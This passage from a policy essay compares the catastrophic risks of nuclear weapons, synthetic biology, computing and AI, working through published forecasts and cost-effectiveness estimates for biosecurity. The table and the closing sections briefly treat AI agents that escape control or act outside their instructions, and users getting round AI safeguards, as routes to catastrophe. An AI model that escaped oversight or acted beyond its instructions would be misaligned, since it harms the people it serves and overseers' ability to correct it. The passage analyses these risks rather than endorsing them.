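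Monitoring by AI companies is harder to judge. If a company had 100 million users, a filter that wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 would flag 1,000 innocent people. The company can respond to a flag by refusing the request, which does far less harm than a police visit. Sending every flag to the police would bring back the base-rate problem, so companies should report only cases with stronger evidence, and independent auditors should check how they decide which cases to report.

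Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and might work only for a time. None of them would stop easy nukes. But a biological attack still requires skill, equipment and materials that most people lack, and narrower monitoring can work while that remains true. If beginners began to do the laboratory work routinely with things they could buy anywhere, the case for broader surveillance would be much stronger. Legislatures could prepare for that without installing any cameras, by debating now which emergency powers they would grant, for how long and under whose control.

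## Deciding how much priority these technologies deserve

Screening, monitoring and defences compete for money with ordinary medicine and efforts to prevent nuclear war. How much they deserve depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be and how much a given sum would reduce the risk.

### The case for acting early

If the number of capable actors doubles every few years, most of the risk lies in the future, so a measure that takes ten years to work should start now. This assumes that the number of people who meet every requirement is growing, which nobody has measured.

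Controls are also easier to set before access spreads. A manufacturer can build a safeguard into a DNA synthesiser before selling it, but nobody can recall an AI model that people have downloaded. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a policy brief from Oxford, notes that only six years passed between Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt and the bombing of Hiroshima. However, acting early assumes that governments can tell which tools will prove dangerous, and the brief considered many of the risks too uncertain for policies aimed at one outcome. It therefore recommended research, risk reviews and better institutions.

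Vaccine factories, stocks of respirators and detection networks take years to build, so a government that waits for the first attack will have them too late. That reasoning depends on the assumption that a defence built today will work against whatever an attacker chooses later.

There are also reasons to expect too little spending. A country that prevents a pandemic gets only a small share of the benefit, regulated industries lobby against the cost, and future generations have no vote. The Future of Humanity Institute estimated that insuring against technological catastrophe was worth at least $200 billion a year. It relied on a guess by participants at a 2008 Oxford conference that the chance of catastrophe this century was 10 per cent, or about 0.1 per cent a year. It also assumed that a catastrophe would destroy a tenth of future economic output, which it valued at $2,000 trillion in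 total. The estimate is proportional to the assumed chance of catastrophe, so it falls to $20 billion if the true chance is 1 per cent a century.

### The four technologies compared

| | Nuclear weapons | Computing | Synthetic biology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A state's resources | One skilled person, or a few hundred dollars of AI use for some attacks | An expert team for a known virus; unknown for a catastrophe | Billions of dollars to train a frontier model; a subscription to use one |
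| Rate of fall | Very slow | Fast | Unmeasured for laboratory skill | Cost of matching an older model halves about every five and a half months |
| Possible scale | Perhaps over a billion deaths | Mostly economic so far | Perhaps over a billion deaths, but undemonstrated | Unknown |
| Chokepoint | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Makers of widely used software | DNA suppliers | Chips and data centres, until a model's parameters are public |
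| Warning time | Often years for a new programme, minutes for a missile | Weeks or months if defenders find the flaw first, otherwise none | Days or weeks after a release | Four to seven months from closed to open models |
| Main route to catastrophe | War between states that already have weapons | Long failure of many essential services | One release of a pathogen that spreads | Help for attackers, or agents that escape control |

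Nuclear weapons are the only one of these technologies that could probably kill a billion people today, and only a few governments could use them on that scale. The case for giving synthetic biology or AI higher priority than nuclear weapons therefore rests mostly on what people may be able to do later.

### Published estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave personal estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) gives his figures as 1 in 6 overall, 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. His book puts nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000. Ord warned that his numbers show only "the right order of magnitude", as *Some thoughts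 on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* records. In a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited* (2024), he judged that the risk of nuclear war had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race.

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the 169 participants included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with strong records of forecasting short-term questions. Both groups thought biology was less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

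*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how the forecasts were collected. Participants first forecast alone, then debated with participants of the same type, then debated in mixed groups, and could revise their answers after each stage. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 any time soon, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. Only 14 participants were biosecurity experts.

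In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median specialist put the chance at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests showed that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

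The specialists thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They estimated a 1.25 per cent chance of an epidemic if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also stopped users from getting round their safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

A newer survey accompanied the 2025 trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 forecasters before the results were known and 65 of them again afterwards, and reported the answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. After the forecasters learned how few beginners had succeeded, their median estimate of the chance of a similar outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. If a later trial found that 25 per cent of beginners succeeded with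 AI and 5 per cent without it, they would put the chance at 0.7 per cent.

The two surveys are hard to reconcile. The specialists' conditional forecast implied that o3's test result would raise the risk to about 1.5 per cent, but the second panel, which answered months after that result, started from 0.3 per cent. The panels differed, and some members may not have known about o3. People may also overestimate how far a single test result will change their minds, which is a reason to treat all such forecasts with caution.

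| Estimate for human-caused disease | Smallest harm counted | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss | 0.03% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 1% of people dead (about 80 million) | 0.05% |
| Tournament biosecurity experts, 2022 | 1% of people dead | 0.14% |
| Specialists, 2025 | 100,000 deaths | 0.3% |
| Mixed panel, after the beginners' trial | 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage | 0.2% |

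The first three rows spread a forecast for a century, or for the years to 2100, evenly over the period.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases, expert judgement and a simple model to estimate the risk. It supposes that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. This would add about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about two million deaths per epidemic. The full *Dual Use AI Capabilities* report gives somewhat higher yearly chances, 0.15 and 1.0 per cent.

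### Why the figures cannot simply be ranked

The estimates concern different events. An epidemic that kills 80 million people is 800 times as deadly as one that kills 100,000, and Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths is 15 times the larger figure. None of the surveys included a question about that threshold. The estimates also cover different periods, and a century-long average is a poor guide to the risk in 2028 if the risk is growing.

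The categories overlap too. If someone uses an AI model to start a pandemic, the deaths could count under AI or biology, and an analyst who adds the two totals may count them twice.

People disagree widely even when they answer the same question. Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is more than 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, while the tournament's participants rated the risk from biology below the risk from nuclear weapons. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed after forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers, but that doesn't necessarily mean the forecasts became more accurate.

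Clancy prefers the superforecasters' estimates, which are much lower than the experts'. In the tournament, the people who best predicted other participants' answers also gave the lowest estimates of extinction risk. The pessimists may also have been pessimistic in general. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance that a natural event, such as an asteroid or volcano, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent among the least worried third. The beginners' trial supports his preference. The median virologist expected 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks and the median superforecaster expected 16 per cent, but only 5.2 per cent did.

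But the superforecasters also failed to foresee how soon AI would match virologists on a written test. They seem to have judged laboratory work better than the speed of AI progress, and estimating future risk requires good judgement about both.

### Weighing the benefits of science against the danger

If biology is becoming dangerous, one response is to slow science down. Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy when he wrote the study, uses his "time of perils" model to ask whether pausing science for a year would do more good than harm.

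He begins with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. Let U be the value of each of their lives, and d the extra chance per year of dying in an engineered pandemic once the time of perils has begun. Another year of science makes that time begin a year sooner. It costs 2dU, because a child who dies that year will never have the grandchild. In return, the grandchild's life becomes better by a fraction x through higher income and a fraction y through better health. The parent should be indifferent when 2d = x + y, or

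d = (x + y) / 2.

Clancy puts x at 0.125 per cent and y at 0.261 per cent, so the break-even d is about 0.19 per cent a year.

His full model covers the world's population. Research takes 74 years on average to benefit people worldwide, while a new pathogen could spread within weeks. He also allows for a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer help to predict it. With these assumptions, the break-even d is between about 0.12 and 0.15 per cent, depending on how he models health.

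Clancy infers from the tournament that the time of perils will begin around 2037 and raise annual mortality by 0.0021 per cent based on the superforecasters' answers, or 0.0385 per cent based on the experts'. At the upper break-even value, the benefits of science outweigh the danger even if mortality rises four times as much as the experts expect. He estimates that a dollar spent on science does 60 to 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

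Including the risk of extinction changes the answer. Clancy infers a yearly chance of extinction of 1 in 625,000 from the superforecasters and 1 in 4,375 from the experts. If the experts are right, a pause is worthwhile for anyone who values humanity's more distant future at more than 100 to 500 years of the present population's wellbeing. That threshold rises to roughly 20,000 to 100,000 years if the superforecasters are right.

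Clancy gives the experts a 25 per cent chance of being right. He thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, in which case a pause would come too late, and a 50 per cent chance that faster science would end the danger sooner. That leaves about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. He doesn't multiply this by the size of the loss, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience, but doing so would decide the matter for someone who thinks the future could be vast.

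He recommends speeding up science and reducing its dangers as separate goals. This is persuasive because the model compares pausing all science with not pausing, so it is not an argument against DNA screening or the oversight of a few dangerous experiments. Those measures would set research back by far less than a year.

### What biosecurity buys

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, ask what it would cost to save a year of life by reducing biological risk. They price one broad measure, which is bringing health systems for people and animals everywhere up to minimum international standards and keeping them there for a century. They put the cost at about $250 billion. The cost per life-year is

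C / (N × L × R),

where C is the $250 billion, N the expected number of events in a century, L the life-years lost in each and R the fraction of the risk that the spending removes. They assume an R of 20 per cent for ordinary attacks, following a World Bank estimate for pandemics. For extinction they assume only 1 per cent, since somebody would probably have designed such a pathogen to defeat medical defences.

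They estimate N in three ways, because there is no record of extinctions to count. The first uses a survey at the 2008 Oxford conference, which gave a 2 per cent chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. The second takes the yearly chance of a pandemic from a study of accidents in influenza research and multiplies it by an admittedly arbitrary 1 in 10,000 chance that the pandemic ends humanity. The third extrapolates from past attacks, where the chance of more than n casualties falls roughly as n^(−0.5) for terrorism and n^(−0.41) for war.

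| Harm | Cost per life-year saved |
|---|---|
| Attacks that kill up to ten people | $25 million to $250 million |
| Attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 | $250,000 to $2.5 million |
| Extinction, from the survey | $0.125 to $5 |
| Extinction, from research accidents | $31 to $1,600 |
| Extinction, from past terrorism and war | $18 to $50 |

Preventing extinction looks cheap because the estimates count future generations. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that, without an extinction, ten billion people would live on Earth at any time for 1.6 million years, which makes L about 10^16 life-years. When they discount future lives at 5 per cent a year, the estimate from terrorism and war rises to between $190,000 and $500,000. Rich countries typically regard anything below $100,000 as good value, so on that estimate ordinary health care would be better value.

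Their table has nothing between 100,000 deaths and extinction, a range that includes catastrophes as Bostrom defines them. Their inputs imply that, at one attack a year and an exponent of 0.5, the chance of an attack that kills 1.2 billion people is about 0.3 per cent a century. If the spending prevented 20 per cent of the deaths, a life-year would cost about $7,000, without counting future generations. If it prevented only 1 per cent, a life-year would cost about $144,000.

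However, one attack a year is a generous assumption, because only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in their data killed anybody. If deadly attacks come once every 42 years, the $7,000 becomes about $300,000. The estimate also extrapolates a very long way, from attacks with at most a few thousand casualties to one that kills over a billion people. Plausible inputs can therefore make biosecurity look either cheap or expensive to a reader who gives no weight to future generations.

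### The sceptical case

The sceptics' best evidence is the historical record. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a count of 24 biological crimes from 1990 to 2015 and 42 bioterrorism incidents from 1972 to 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats. The crimes killed one person. States have done much more harm. They used, or may have used, biological weapons 18 times between 1915 and 2000, mostly before the Biological Weapons Convention. One Japanese attack on China in the Second World War caused an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people, which is still a tiny fraction of 1.2 billion.

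In a 2005 study for the US Army War College, which Chyba cites as a sceptical analysis, the arms-control researcher Milton Leitenberg argued that American officials had systematically exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism. He thought they reasoned from what terrorists might do in theory and paid too little attention to what terrorists had shown they could do. He also warned that the exaggeration could be dangerous. An al Qaeda memo said that the group had learned of such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. His warning applies to anyone who publicises that a dangerous technology is becoming easier to use.

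Another objection is that natural disease kills far more people than bioterrorism has. In the Kampala Compact, participants at an African meeting in October 2005 accepted that a biological attack could be catastrophic for Africa, but they objected to treating biological weapons separately from infectious disease and other key public-health issues.

A public bet partly tested one of the pessimists' forecasts. The astronomer Martin Rees predicted in 2002 that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event starting by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker later bet against him. Covid-19 appeared within that period and killed millions, so the result depends on whether the virus came from a laboratory accident, which investigators have not settled. If it came from animals, Pinker was right. But a million casualties is far below Bostrom's line, so either result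 would be weak evidence about the chance of a global catastrophe.

### Replies to the sceptics

A short list of small attacks is weak evidence about large ones. Most American deaths from terrorism happened on a single day in September 2001, so anyone who estimated the danger from earlier attacks would have badly underestimated it. Some groups have also wanted to kill on a vast scale but lacked the ability, which a falling threshold would supply. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons in order to cause human extinction. An American group called R.I.S.E. planned to kill most of humanity to protect nature.

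Disease can also destroy a population under some conditions. Three Native American peoples lost between 86 and 98 per cent of their members after Europeans brought several new diseases at once. War and displacement probably added to those deaths, and modern medicine would prevent many such deaths today. The cases therefore show only that losses on that scale are possible.

Chyba accepts much of Leitenberg's warning. He thinks the problem is real but that "apocalyptic dramatization" will eventually damage its credibility, and he wants analysts to study motives as carefully as capabilities. Few have done so, which is one reason it is still so uncertain whether a capable person will attack.

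The best answer to the Kampala Compact is to begin with measures that also work against natural outbreaks. Better health systems are the main example, and in 2014 only a third of countries reported meeting international standards. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 3.62 per cent chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years by 2100. That is at least 2.9 million expected deaths. If Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion prevented 20 per cent of them, and each death prevented saved 50 years of life, each year saved would cost about $8,600. If most victims were old and each death prevented saved only ten years, each year would cost about $43,000. Both figures are good value by rich countries' standards, even if there is never a deliberate attack.

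Poor countries can often save lives for less. Eradicating smallpox cost about $1.5 billion in 2017 money and saved millions of lives, at perhaps a few hundred dollars each. The Kampala objection is therefore still good if rich countries take the money from existing health aid, but much weaker if they take it from defence budgets.

Controls such as DNA screening have to justify their cost solely by preventing attacks and accidents. Some cost so little that they are worth funding even if their chance of success is small. In 2017, for example, the Biological Weapons Convention had a support staff of three and cost less than $1 million to run, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and a budget of about $77 million.

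### What would put nuclear war or AI first

A rough calculation shows which inputs determine the order. The newer panel put the chance of a human-caused outbreak with 100,000 deaths at 0.2 per cent a year. If the exponent of 0.5 for terrorism applies, an event 12,000 times as deadly is about 110 times rarer, so the yearly chance of a human-caused pandemic that kills 1.2 billion people would be about 1 in 55,000.

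If one nuclear war in ten would kill that many people, a nuclear war every 5,500 years on average would pose the same risk as biology. If the yearly chance of nuclear war is 1 in 1,000, which the 81 years since 1945 are too few to rule out, nuclear risk is more than five times as high as biological risk. At that same yearly chance, nuclear risk would be lower than biological risk if only one war in 100 killed that many. That share depends largely on whether smoke from burning cities would cause a worldwide famine, so research on that question could change the ranking more than another survey of biologists would.

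Biological risk can overtake nuclear risk if it grows faster. If biological risk doubled every two years and nuclear risk stayed at five and a half times today's biological risk, the two would be equal in about five years. With a doubling time of ten years, that would take about 25 years. A new arms race or more nuclear weapons on high alert would delay this by raising nuclear risk.

AI is harder to rank because it affects the other risks. If it raised the chance of an epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, as the specialists' conditional forecast implies, four-fifths of the resulting risk would depend on AI. Safeguards on models might then be the most effective form of biosecurity, and their budget could reasonably count as spending on either AI or biosecurity.

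For AI agents that act outside their instructions, the earlier example with invented values gave ten harmful incidents a year. At that rate, the risk from AI would match the risk from biology if one incident in 550,000 became a catastrophe. If the use of agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year and safeguards did not improve, the risk would be about 21 times higher after two years. Nobody knows what share of incidents could become catastrophic. It would rise if agents gained control of laboratories, weapons or power grids, and fall if developers could reliably correct every copy of a model. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI implies that he is much less confident in such corrections than the superforecasters seem to be.

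The largest risk should not automatically get the most money. Suppose that nuclear risk is five and a half times as high as biological risk, but that the same sum would cut biological risk by 20 per cent and nuclear risk by only 2 per cent. Governments would then prevent almost twice as much harm by spending the money on reducing biological risk.
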